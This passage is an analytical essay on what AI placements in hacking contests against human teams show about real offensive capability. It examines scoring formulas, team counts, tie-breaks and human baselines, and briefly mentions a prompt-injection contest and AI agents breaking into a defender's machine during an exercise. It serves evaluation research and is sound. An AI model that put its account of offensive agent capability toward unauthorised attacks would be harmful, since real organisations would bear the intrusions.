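# What competition rankings against human teams reveal about real-world AI offensive capability

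## Hacking contests and the inference drawn from them

In a capture the flag (CTF) hacking contest, teams solve security challenges and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string of text, the flag. The format began at the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s, and students, hobbyists and professionals have played it since. AI systems now compete too, often on the same scoreboard as people. In March 2026 Tenzai, an Israeli start-up that builds software to attack its clients' systems with their permission, announced that its AI had ranked in the top 1% across six CTF sites. OODA Loop, a security news site, ran the story under the headline "This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions".

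In SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026), Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, used the ranking to make a claim about real-world capability. He first said that the system did better than roughly 99% of "people who participate in these competitions". In the next sentence he described those people as "more than 125,000 human experts", and two sentences later he said Tenzai was bringing "elite offensive capabilities" to organisations on demand. The ranking supports the first claim at most. Calling the participants experts requires evidence about who plays on these sites, and the claim about elite offence requires evidence from outside the competitions.

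Policy documents also rely on placements. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports its point about criminals using AI by citing an agent that "placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition". Figures like this change as people repeat them. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a news site for legal and data professionals, described an agent that found 77% of the planted flaws in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and therefore placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. This account is wrong, because the final had seven entrants, all machines, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists the 77% as a total for the round. The rank appears to come from a different contest, held five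 months earlier.

Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran that earlier contest, and they had a decent reason for ranking AI and people on one scoreboard. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) calls the result a "more interpretable and policy-relevant signal than traditional benchmark scores". Few people know what a 40% benchmark score means, but most people think they know what beating 90% of humans means. Petrov and Volkov also expected start-ups to enter for the marketing value of such a result, but none of the nine they invited accepted. A year later, Tenzai made a claim in the same form, giving the percentage of humans beaten.

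Other placements have led to the opposite conclusion. An AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the 2026 finals of Codegate, a large Korean contest, and 유 (2026) concluded in the headline, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, that AI had not yet surpassed humans. But the subheading attributes victory to a strategy of combining several AI models, so the teams that beat the AI entrant were apparently using AI too.

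### Contests and their neighbours

Most CTFs are Jeopardy-style, with a fixed board of separate challenges and no opponent acting against the solver. In the usual format, as described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), every team receives the same challenges, each with a short description and something to work on, such as a program, source code, a recording of network traffic, a disk image or a live server that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Harder challenges carry more points, the team with the most points wins, and speed commonly breaks ties. In the 24-hour campus contest that Tang and colleagues ran, 17 challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each.

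Organisers sort challenges into categories, which call for rather different skills:

- **Cryptography:** breaking encryption that somebody designed or used badly.
- **Reverse engineering:** working out what a finished program does without its source code.
- **Web exploitation:** making a website do or reveal something its builders meant to prevent.
- **Binary exploitation**, which players call "pwn": taking control of a running program, typically through an error in how it handles memory.
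- **Forensics:** recovering information from disks, files or recorded traffic.

The contests called "CTFs" in headlines vary even more in difficulty than in subject. Tang and colleagues put picoCTF, which is for school pupils, at the easy end, university contests such as CSAW in the middle, and DEF CON's contest at the top.

In an attack-defence contest, teams attack each other's systems while keeping their own running. In a related format, teams only defend. Both formats pit teams against opponents who adapt, unlike the challenges in a Jeopardy-style contest. At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, ten student teams and one team of AI agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, protected a network in San Antonio against professional hackers. According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), the attackers were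 expected to bring malware that the defenders had never seen. The AI team used up to 32 agents, compared with eight students on each of the other teams, and finished seventh of 11.

Two other settings often come up alongside contests. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) defines bug bounty programmes, which are standing offers, as paying rewards for the responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities. The targets are real products, so a bounty hunter may spend weeks on software with nothing to find, whereas a CTF challenge contains a flaw that its author put there and knows can be exploited. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks of many steps. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models beat the hardest range that the UK's AI Security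 Institute had built. There was no human field to rank the models against, so the result yields no percentile.

### What an AI entrant consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. To compete, it needs a harness, which *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines as the software that provides tools and executes the model's actions. The model and harness together make an agent, which works in a loop. The model reasons about the next step and writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent submits a correct flag or runs out of turns or money.

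*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the parts of a typical contest agent. The harness collects the challenge's description, its files and the address of any server. The model inspects them with the same tools human players use, forms a hypothesis about the weakness and tests it. Many harnesses add a memory of what has already failed and a separate checker, because models tend to mistake a plausible explanation for a working solution. Some also run several models at once. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) describes a winning team whose small, quick model solved the easy challenges while a slower one reasoned about the rest, and a coordinator passed useful discoveries between them. "An AI" on a scoreboard can therefore be one model in a loop or several working together.

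### How machines came to compete

The first big hacking contest for machines was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-defence tournament held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven autonomous systems competed, none of them using language models, and no human teams took part. Each system had to find flaws in programs it had never analysed, prove that they were exploitable, attack its opponents' copies and repair its own. Shapira stresses that a system could lose points for a repair that stopped an attack but broke the service, so it could not win by switching off everything suspicious. Play lasted nearly ten hours on an operating system built for the contest, which removed much of the complexity of ordinary computers. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It showed that a machine could run the whole cycle of finding, exploiting and patching flaws in a simplified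 environment, but it was ranked only against other machines.

AI entries in contests against people became common in 2025. Palisade's contest in March set AI agents against an open field, and the best of them finished in the top 5% of registered teams. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests that year. In November the system described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), an ordinary commercial model with off-the-shelf tools, won a contest at Florida State University with 215 points to the best human team's 205. Twenty-two teams in that contest solved at least one challenge. When Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on their campus challenges, the strongest scored enough for second place, for $96.32 in model fees. In April 2026 Include Security judged that AI still could not solve most challenges at two of the top contests, DEF CON and hxp, without human help. Some organisers have banned language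 models, as LakeCTF, at the Swiss university EPFL, did for its 2026 final.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attack on a real organisation has more parts than a single challenge. The attacker chooses a target, learns what it runs, and gets in through a flaw in exposed software, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong file. The first machine is rarely the one that matters, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions. Throughout the attack, they have to avoid being noticed by people and monitoring software. The goal may be to steal data, lock files for ransom, knock a service offline or keep access for later.

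In practice, the stages overlap. During the San Antonio exercise, David Cowen, one of the professional attackers, left some agents working while he went out to buy lunch. One agent noticed that a defending team had installed new software, found the software's default password in a database, broke into the machine and shared the password with the other agents. By then the agents had gained entry and begun to move through a network. The organisers, however, had already chosen the target.

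### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the inference from scoreboard to world starts from a fact, that an AI placed in the top x% of a contest against human teams, and needs six premises:

1. The placement reflects the challenges solved, and not the scoring rules.
2. The human field has the skill that people attribute to it.
3. The challenges are a fair sample of the skills the contest is supposed to test.
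4. The AI solved the challenges, and did not recall or copy the answers.
5. What its makers entered is what an attacker would have.
6. Skill shown under contest conditions carries over to operations.

The conclusion is that in real attacks the AI would perform like the top x% of people.

Claude's results from the spring of 2025 show how misleading it can be to infer an AI's offensive capability from its contest ranking without checking the premises. In March, Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, in the top 3%. On 4 April it entered PlaidCTF, an expert contest, and solved no challenges, as did about 70% of the teams there. By that inference, the same AI was among the top few per cent of attackers and, within a month, unable to get started. The results differed because the contests had different competitors and challenges, and a percentile depends on both as well as on the AI's ability.

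Each premise can fail in either direction, so a rank may overstate or understate capability. The scoring, for example, can depend on details that have little to do with hacking ability. At the BSidesSF contest in 2026, an AI entry from Veria Labs finished first of 688 teams, but Shapira points out that 16 teams had the same maximum score and a tie-break decided first place. A year earlier, in Palisade's contest, the researcher who was meant to launch Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that the delay lowered Claude's rank by eight places.

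Open contests take anyone who registers, so the human field can be weaker than "human experts" implies. It can also be stronger than "humans" implies, because teams may include AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reported that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Team size also complicates the comparison. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) counts roughly 73 participants in the joint Brazilian entry, and an AI that loses to a team that large may still be better than any one of its members.

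Petrov and Volkov wanted their first event to be easy for AI teams to join, so they used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. The results therefore overstate the ability of an agent that is poor at dealing with live servers. A contest for the world's best players has the opposite bias, because its puzzles are chosen to defeat experts. A score of zero there doesn't show how the AI would do against an unpatched server with a well-known flaw.

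Sceptics' first objection, a reasonable one, is that an AI may have recalled solutions from its training data. Tenzai told SecurityBrief UK that access to write-ups (published solutions) was restricted for a portion of its challenges, so the AI may have seen solutions to the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accidental training on test material among the ways a score can overstate performance. But discounting everything an AI remembers would be a mistake, because attackers often reuse published techniques. An agent that recalls the right one has a useful skill, even if that skill is less impressive than the scoreboard suggests.

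The AI system entered in a contest may be better or worse than the one an attacker would have. Tenzai used tailored versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a criminal might have neither the engineers to do the tailoring nor accounts that the companies would leave open. Conversely, Palisade's own agents did poorly in a second, larger contest because their harness could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude once failed to log on to a server because the server displayed an animated aquarium drawn in text to every visitor, which filled the model's working memory. An attacker working alongside the agent would have fixed that in a minute.

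According to Shapira, a CTF supplies an isolated target, an explicit objective, a known answer format, and an environment designed to contain at least one vulnerability. Real targets come with none of these, and real defenders can throw the attacker out. But real attackers, unlike contestants, can skip whatever is hard. In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth among about 180 teams. Over the next two days it solved two more and fell to 39th. A contestant is judged on the final rank, but an attacker with a thousand possible victims, and no need to break into any particular one, might care more about how much Claude solved in the first hour.

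## How a placement is calculated

Every contest needs scoring rules to turn the challenges each team solved into a ranking. The simplest rule gives each challenge a fixed number of points, as Tang and colleagues did on their campus. But the organisers then have to guess in advance how hard each challenge will be, and a bad guess can make an easy challenge worth too many points. Many contests avoid guessing by starting each challenge at a high value and reducing that value each time another team solves it.

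CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a page of documentation for contest software, gives a formula for this. The organisers choose a starting value, a minimum, and the number of solves at which the challenge reaches that minimum (the "decay"). Then:

value = start − (start − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

With a start of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 40, a challenge is worth 400 points after 20 solves and 100 after 40 or more. A challenge that only one team solved is then worth as much as five that 40 teams solved. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) has the same start and minimum but subtracts 10 points per solve, so the same challenge would be worth about 300 after 20 solves. *Scoring providers*, the documentation for another contest platform, rCTF, lists six formulas, which use the number of solves, the timing or both.

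The reductions apply to every team that solved the challenge, including the early ones, so AI entrants can lower human teams' scores. If 20 human teams solve the challenge in the example and 20 AI agents then solve it too, each human team loses 300 points. Organisers can prevent this by hiding the AI teams, because CTFd leaves hidden teams out of the count. Since values fall with each solve, a few rare solves can also be worth more than many common ones, so an agent that solves all the easy challenges may rank lower than its number of solves would suggest. According to Include Security, this is why the challenges that AI can't solve still decide who wins the hardest contests.

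Speed can count as well. Some contests reward the first team to solve a challenge, which players call "first blood". *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to trick an AI system with planted instructions. The first team to solve a level got full points, and later teams got progressively less, down to 75%. If teams had equal scores, the one that had solved its levels sooner on average ranked higher. Tie-breaks of this kind have decided some of the most widely quoted AI placements.

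### Registered teams and active teams

A percentile is a team's rank divided by the size of the field, which can usually be counted in more than one way. Palisade's first contest, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours in March 2025 with 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. The best AI entrant, CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, came 20th. That put it in the top 5% of registered teams, or the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

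A week later CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest with more varied challenges, and came 859th. That put it in the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 22% of the 3,994 active teams, meaning those that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov round these down to the top 10% and top 21%, and write that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported this as about 90% of human teams. The 90% figure counts all registered teams, and among active teams it is 78%.

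The table works out both percentages for five entries, using standings from Petrov and Volkov and, for picoCTF, from Anthropic.

| Contest and entrant | Challenges solved | Rank | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| AI vs. Humans, Claude (Anthropic) | 19 of 20 | 30th | top 7.4% | top 19.0% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
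| Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199th | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |
| picoCTF, Claude (Anthropic) | 32 of 41 | 297th | top 2.8% | top 4.5% |

React&Plan, one of Palisade's own agents, solved two of 62 challenges. It beat 60% of the teams that registered, but it was in the bottom fifth of the teams that solved at least one challenge. In that contest, a single solve was enough to put a team in the top half of registered teams.

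The size of the distortion varies between contests, so there is no standard correction. Counting only active teams instead of all registered teams multiplies the percentage by about 2.6 in AI vs. Humans, 2.0 in Cyber Apocalypse and 1.6 in picoCTF. Inactive teams are also not split evenly between the AI and human sides. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which roughly 73% of teams using AI solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Counting all registered teams therefore adds proportionally more idle teams to the human side and makes human teams look weaker than those that played.

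The active field sensibly leaves out teams that signed up and never came back, but it also leaves out teams that tried hard and failed, and an entrant deserves some credit for beating them. In PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams solved nothing, counting only active teams would remove Claude itself. A better field would be the teams that made an attempt. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, used roughly this field for a contest on attacking language models. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* counts 217 active participants, who attempted challenges, among 504 registrants. The information needed to identify these teams often exists. Hack The Box, which ran both of the Palisade events, already records when a participant first downloads the files or starts the server, in order to estimate how hard its challenges are.

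Even the number of active teams varies by source. For AI vs. Humans, Petrov and Volkov count 158 (152 human and six AI), while Anthropic counts 161. Alias Robotics' own report on CAI, by Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gives 163 and ranks CAI 21st instead of 20th. The sources also differ on the AI entrants. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, whereas Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. The percentile stays between 12% and 13% with any of these team counts, so the differences between them matter far less than the choice between 158 and 403.

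### When many teams have the same score

In AI vs. Humans, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, according to Hack The Box. The highest a team that missed one could place was therefore 20th, which is where CAI finished. In Petrov and Volkov's table, the three other agents with 19 solves came 21st, 30th and 33rd, and an agent with 18 came 34th. So all 14 teams from 20th to 33rd must have solved 19 challenges and were ranked only by speed. Among active teams, the fastest of the 14 was in the top 13% and the slowest in the top 21%.

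One more solve would have lifted any of these agents into the top 20, and one fewer would have dropped CAI by at least 13 places. A ranking this sensitive to a single challenge is a poor measure of small differences in skill. The organisers had calibrated the difficulty so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half the challenges, but the entrants did much better. Several agents solved nearly every challenge, and the contest had no harder ones to distinguish between them.

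Claude's late start shows how much the tie-break could move a rank. Claude lost 32 minutes, about 1% of the contest. Anthropic replotted Claude's solves as if it had started on time and concluded that it would have come 22nd instead of 30th, with the same 19 challenges solved. Anthropic adds that Claude would then have been first among eight AI teams, but Petrov and Volkov's standings put two other agents ahead of that position, in 20th and 21st place.

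The number of places a team lost by finishing later depended on how many other teams finished in between. Half an hour could make a difference of eight places, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team, which placed only one spot lower in Petrov and Volkov's table.

Speed is a real ability that an attacker might well want, but an AI team can also gain speed by running more copies of its agent. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges, and suggests that one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still. A rank decided by speed therefore reflects both how many copies the operators ran and how good the agent was at hacking.

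By March 2026, the scoring ceiling affected even first place, as 16 teams tied with full marks at BSidesSF. The winning agent solved all 52 challenges, according to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, the developers' description of their own system. In *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026), the standings on the contest results site CTFtime, the agent is listed first of 688 teams, but the next 15 have the same 6,244 points. First place alone would put the agent in the top 0.2%, but the number of solves only supports placing it among the 16 tied teams, in the top 2.3%.

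CTFtime also awards rating points, which feed a ranking of teams across contests. It gave Veria Labs 50, the runner-up 37.5 and the team in 16th place 26.563. These values fit the formula 25 × (team's score ÷ top score + 1 ÷ place). The top 16 teams all had the same score, so their rating points differ only because of the tie-break, which gave Veria Labs nearly twice as many points as the 16th-place team for solving the same challenges.

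Include Security also entered, using a commercial coding agent and a one-line prompt, and finished 17th with 97% of the maximum score. Its author had come fifth playing alone in 2025, when only the winning team got close to solving everything. In 2026, every challenge had at least 25 solves. The author says that the top ten teams had automated the whole process, with programs that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags, so most challenges were solved within minutes of release. Under those conditions, first place went to the team with the best-organised automation. The author says that beating the other teams takes more agents, better agents and better processors, and therefore more money.

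Falling point values couldn't separate the leaders, because teams that solve every challenge get the same score under any formula that counts only solves. The falling values had also lost much of their effect among lower-ranked teams. Most challenges had probably dropped to a minimum of 100 points, since the maximum score averages 120 points per challenge and many scores are round hundreds.

Other contests have had similar ties. At boroCTF in June 2026, four of 819 teams tied for the top score (CTFtime, 2026). In Hack The Box's annual contest for company teams, the number of teams that cleared every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, Help Net Security reports. More of the top places therefore depend on tie-breaks, but the increase doesn't measure how much the teams improved, because the set of challenges changed between those years.

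### Peak ranks and final ranks

A developer can also report the best position an agent held at any point during a contest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report both this and the final rank for CAI's 2025 season. The table leaves out NeuroGrid, where CAI came first against only AI teams.

| Contest | Teams, by the authors' count | Peak rank | Final rank | Time CAI played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6th, at 3 hours | 21st | 3 hours |
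| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd, at 3 hours | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | over 1,200 | 1st, at 7–8 hours | 6th | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th, at 24 hours | 21st | 24 hours |

The paper explains the falls by saying that the final ranks show "the impact of planned pauses" in the agent's play. This is fair for Cyber Apocalypse, where, by the paper's count, CAI played for three of the 72 hours available and 837 teams overtook it after it stopped. Its final rank compares three hours of work by an agent with up to three days of work by people, and probably understates what CAI could have done.

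But 22nd isn't a good estimate of where CAI would have finished. After three hours, a scoreboard partly reflects who started promptly, and many teams that will eventually score well may have barely begun. Agents also tend to solve what they can quickly and then get stuck. Claude fell from fourth to 39th in the Airbnb contest, though nobody reported pausing it. CAI might have done better than that with more time, but its first three hours don't show that it would have.

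In AI vs. Humans, the pause may have made no difference. CAI had solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and Anthropic says every AI team failed the remaining one. Hack The Box says AI teams appeared in the top 20 during the contest but fell below it because of that challenge. If CAI could not have solved it either, another 45 hours would not have changed its placement.

The 48-hour Dragos contest in October 2025 gives the best evidence because the same company published a detailed account of it. The challenges concerned operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI took the lead at hour 7 with 11,700 points and that a human team had overtaken it by hour 10. CAI solved its last challenge after 20.3 hours, and its operators suspended it at hour 24.

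By then CAI had solved 32 of the 34 challenges. One of the remaining two was solved by no team, and only the top three teams solved the other, a 1,000-point program called Moot Force. CAI had already tried both and failed, even with a person's help on Moot Force. So the pause lowered CAI's placement only if CAI would otherwise have solved Moot Force on the second day. The paper's reasons for stopping include that the remaining challenges needed knowledge or insight "beyond current autonomous capabilities".

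CAI presumably came sixth rather than fourth because it lost points for using hints. CAI and the teams in fourth and fifth place had each solved 32 challenges and had 18,900 points before deductions. CAI reached that total first, as neither of the other teams had reached it by hour 24. But its operators took every available hint as the agent attempted each challenge, and each hint reduced its score. Without the deductions, CAI would have ranked higher, although solving a challenge with every hint is a weaker result than solving it without any.

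In Pointer Overflow, by contrast, CAI joined on day 51 of 64. It reached 14th place against teams that had been collecting points for weeks, so an early start can't explain its peak rank. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that CAI would have reached the maximum score about 80 hours after joining, roughly 20 hours after it stopped. This assumes that it would have solved the remaining challenges at the same average rate as the earlier ones. But CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only 14 more in the rest of its run, as one would expect if it had solved the easy ones first.

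A peak rank is also the best of many moments, chosen after the contest ends. Other teams have peaks too. At Dragos, the eventual winners had 7,300 points after two hours, when CAI had 2,900. Comparing one entrant's best moment with everyone else's position at that moment flatters almost any entrant that was ever near the front. The paper also averages CAI's five peaks to get a mean around the 99th percentile. It puts none of the five below 97.8, but one of them was sixth of 163 teams, which is only the 96th percentile. The paper seems to have used the 403 registered teams instead, which would make it the 98th.

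The same data can support a narrower claim about speed. At Dragos, CAI reached 10,000 points, about half of those available, in 5.42 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams, but one of those teams didn't reach 10,000 until hour 20, which slowed the average. CAI was about ten minutes, or 3%, faster than the fastest human team. That is still a strong result, since the agent kept up with the quickest people in the contest on the first half of the points. However, it gives little information about the last few challenges, which decided the top places.

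### What to report beside a rank

Readers could see most of these problems if rank announcements also included four facts: the number of challenges solved out of the total, the number of active teams and what "active" means, the number of teams with the same score, and the hours the entrant played. In AI vs. Humans, for example, CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in three hours of a 48-hour contest. Of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge, 19 solved all 20 and 13 others had the same score as CAI. "Top 5%" is also a true description of that result, but readers can't work out these details from it.

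At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges in three hours. Without those figures, a reader could mistake 859th for the limit of what CAI could do, or 22nd for a result it achieved. At BSidesSF, the number of ties matters most, and comparing the 16 leaders would require the time of each solve and the number of agents each team ran. Petrov and Volkov published the full performance data for AI vs. Humans, so readers can use a different denominator.

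## Who the human competitors are

A human baseline is the human performance that researchers compare with an AI's result. In a well-run study the researchers choose the participants, but anyone can enter an open contest, so a claim to have beaten "human experts" in one depends on who entered.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe several flawed comparisons, including a study that claimed a program had outperformed people at classifying images but had tested only one person. They advise researchers to choose people with a known level of expertise, set them the same tasks as the machine, check that they are making an effort, and report how much their scores vary. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications,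 how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

Interpreting an AI's rank in a hacking contest requires knowing how skilled the human teams were, how hard they tried, how many hours they played, how many members they had, and whether they could use the same tools as the AI. Scoreboards record hardly any of this. Team size varies a lot. The 8,129 teams at Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 members, an average of 2.3 per team, while the ten teams in LakeCTF's 2026 final had eight each.

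Researchers can avoid the problem by recruiting people whose skill they know. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, used ten professionals on a live network. The sample is small, but readers at least know what kind of people the AI beat.

### Schoolchildren and professionals on one scoreboard

Petrov and Volkov write that the people in their two open contests ranged from casual entrants to professional CTF players. One participant in AI vs. Humans had spent years on internationally ranked teams. In the percentile, that person counts as one human team, and so does someone who solved one easy challenge and logged off.

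Some contests have a narrower field. Claude placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, where most competitors were school pupils. The Airbnb contest, according to Anthropic, was for teams of up to five people from leading technology companies. Claude finished 39th there, only in the top 22%, but that may well be the more impressive result.

Tang and colleagues asked the participants on their campus about their experience. Of the 41 people in their table, 17 had never played in a CTF and another 19 had played in one to four. They rated three of the 41 as experts. The best autonomous agent's score, good enough for second place, was therefore a strong result against a field of mostly undergraduates with little or no contest experience.

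The mix of human teams can greatly change an agent's ranking. Suppose 600 casual teams, 350 student teams and 50 expert teams enter a contest, and an agent beats every casual and student team but loses to every expert team. It finishes 51st of 1,001, in about the top 5%. If the casual teams had not entered, it would have finished 51st of 401, in about the top 13%, and against the experts alone it would have come last. If another 4,000 casual teams had entered, it would have finished in about the top 1%.

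The agent solved the same challenges in every version. Its performance supports the claim that it did better than the student teams and worse than the expert teams. That claim stays true however many casual teams register, but few announcements include such comparisons because organisers of open contests rarely know which teams belong to which group.

The Codegate finals of July 2026 came close to being a real version of this example. KAIST, a Korean university, and the Codegate security forum built an AI entrant that competed as a guest in both divisions. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it came 18th in the general division and second in the junior division, for under-19s. Each division had 20 human finalists, so the same AI was in the bottom fifth of one field and the top 10% of the other. The finals also differed in other ways, since juniors competed alone for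 12 hours, general teams competed for 24, and the rules allowed different challenges in each division. Still, the headline in 유 that AI had yet to surpass humans used the general result, while one based on the junior result could have said that AI beat 19 of the 20 human finalists.

Eighteenth place also looks better given who the other teams were. CTFtime lists 388 teams on the scoreboard of the general qualifier, competing for 19 places in the final. The previous year's winner took the twentieth. The AI finished ahead of three of these highly selected teams, so it might have placed well in the qualifier and ranked in a much higher percentile of that open field.

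### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, which it calls the largest controlled comparison of AI agents and people on cybersecurity tasks. Human-only teams and teams using AI agents had 72 hours to work on the same 36 challenges, which covered nine subjects and four levels of difficulty. They played in separate events with separate scoreboards. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives these results:

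| | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 87 | 441 |
| Average share of challenges solved, among teams with a solve | 27% | 16% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. For each challenge, it divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Since there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, a challenge solved by one team on each side would count as an eightfold advantage for AI.

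Averaging the solve rates first and then dividing instead gives an advantage of about 2.7, based on the table's figures. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the advantage is 1.7. Much of the 3.2 therefore comes from human teams that attempted challenges but solved none, and some comes from the averaging method.

The advantage also shrinks among stronger teams. Hack The Box measured it at 2.84 times for the top 25% of each side, 2.3 times for the top 10% and 1.69 times for the top 5%. If the percentages apply within each side, the last comparison is between about six AI teams and 48 human teams, so one or two unusual AI teams could change it a lot. Still, a shrinking advantage is what one would expect in a field of mixed skill. An average over all the human teams mostly describes beginners, and an AI's lead over beginners is a poor guide to its lead over experts.

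The speed gap, by contrast, was wider among the top teams. Among all teams that solved a given challenge, AI teams were 43% faster, and in the top 5% they were about four times as fast. Hack The Box summarises the results at the top as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable", though a 69% higher solve rate is also a fairly large difference in capability.

The best human team solved every challenge, including three that no AI team solved. Part of this lead may come from there being 958 human teams and only 120 AI teams, since the best team in a larger group will usually be better even if the groups are equally strong on average. But all 120 AI teams had a chance at those three challenges, so group size can't fully explain why none of them succeeded. Their failure is decent evidence of a limit on what these agents could do at the time.

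People were also involved on the AI side. Hack The Box says that humans oversaw the agents, and 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes this work for the team that came fifth. 0ca launched the agents, watched for moments when they gave up and encouraged them to try something else. 0ca says that no challenge was solved manually, but switched to what 0ca calls a more interactive approach, with a coding assistant, for five of them. A person who recognizes that an agent has quit too early adds some skill, even without working on the challenge directly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that mixing autonomous and human-assisted results makes comparisons between systems unreliable, and the 120 AI teams may well have included both.

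### Who chose which side

NeuroGrid gave both sides the same challenges and time limit, but teams chose for themselves which event to enter. The AI event required a working agent, some effort to connect it to the contest and, for most teams, money for model fees, while the human event required only a registration form. The AI event also offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three. Because it was harder to enter, its entrants were likely to be more committed, and many probably knew more about security as well.

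Selection could explain why a larger share of AI teams solved at least one challenge, but so could agents helping weak teams get their first flag. Hack The Box's data can't separate the two, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole gap to AI or dismiss it as selection. The 1.7 figure doesn't settle this either, because it excludes teams with no solves, including any human team that would have solved a challenge with an agent's help.

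Near the top, selection could have worked against the AI side. A strong player who likes solving puzzles had good reason to enter the human event. The AI competitor 0ca was short of money and time, began cautiously with a free model, and did not try the agent that solved four more challenges, two of them hard, until the last day. The AI results therefore include some teams that spent much less than they could have.

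*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a study of a novice who used an AI system on challenges from a national contest. It acknowledges a similar bias in its own comparison, since people confident with AI tools may be more likely to take part. The standard remedy is to recruit one group and decide at random who gets the AI. Open contests can't easily do this because people enter to play the way they enjoy.

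Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for company teams, shows how strong this kind of selection can be. The company's report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, counts 54 teams with at least one account designated for an AI agent. Seventeen of them finished in the top 25 and another 16 in the next 75. These teams were probably strong before they adopted agents, since only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, and the active accounts together earned 4.6% of the points. Hack The Box also says that the association doesn't prove that agents caused the better results.

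The 4.6% is probably too low a measure of AI's contribution, because a player who pastes a challenge into a chatbot and submits the answer from an ordinary account would presumably count as a human. The median solve also came sooner, at 13.8 hours after the start in 2026 compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. Hack The Box regards AI as a leading cause of the speedup, but the challenges, the teams and their preparation changed too.

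### When the human teams use AI

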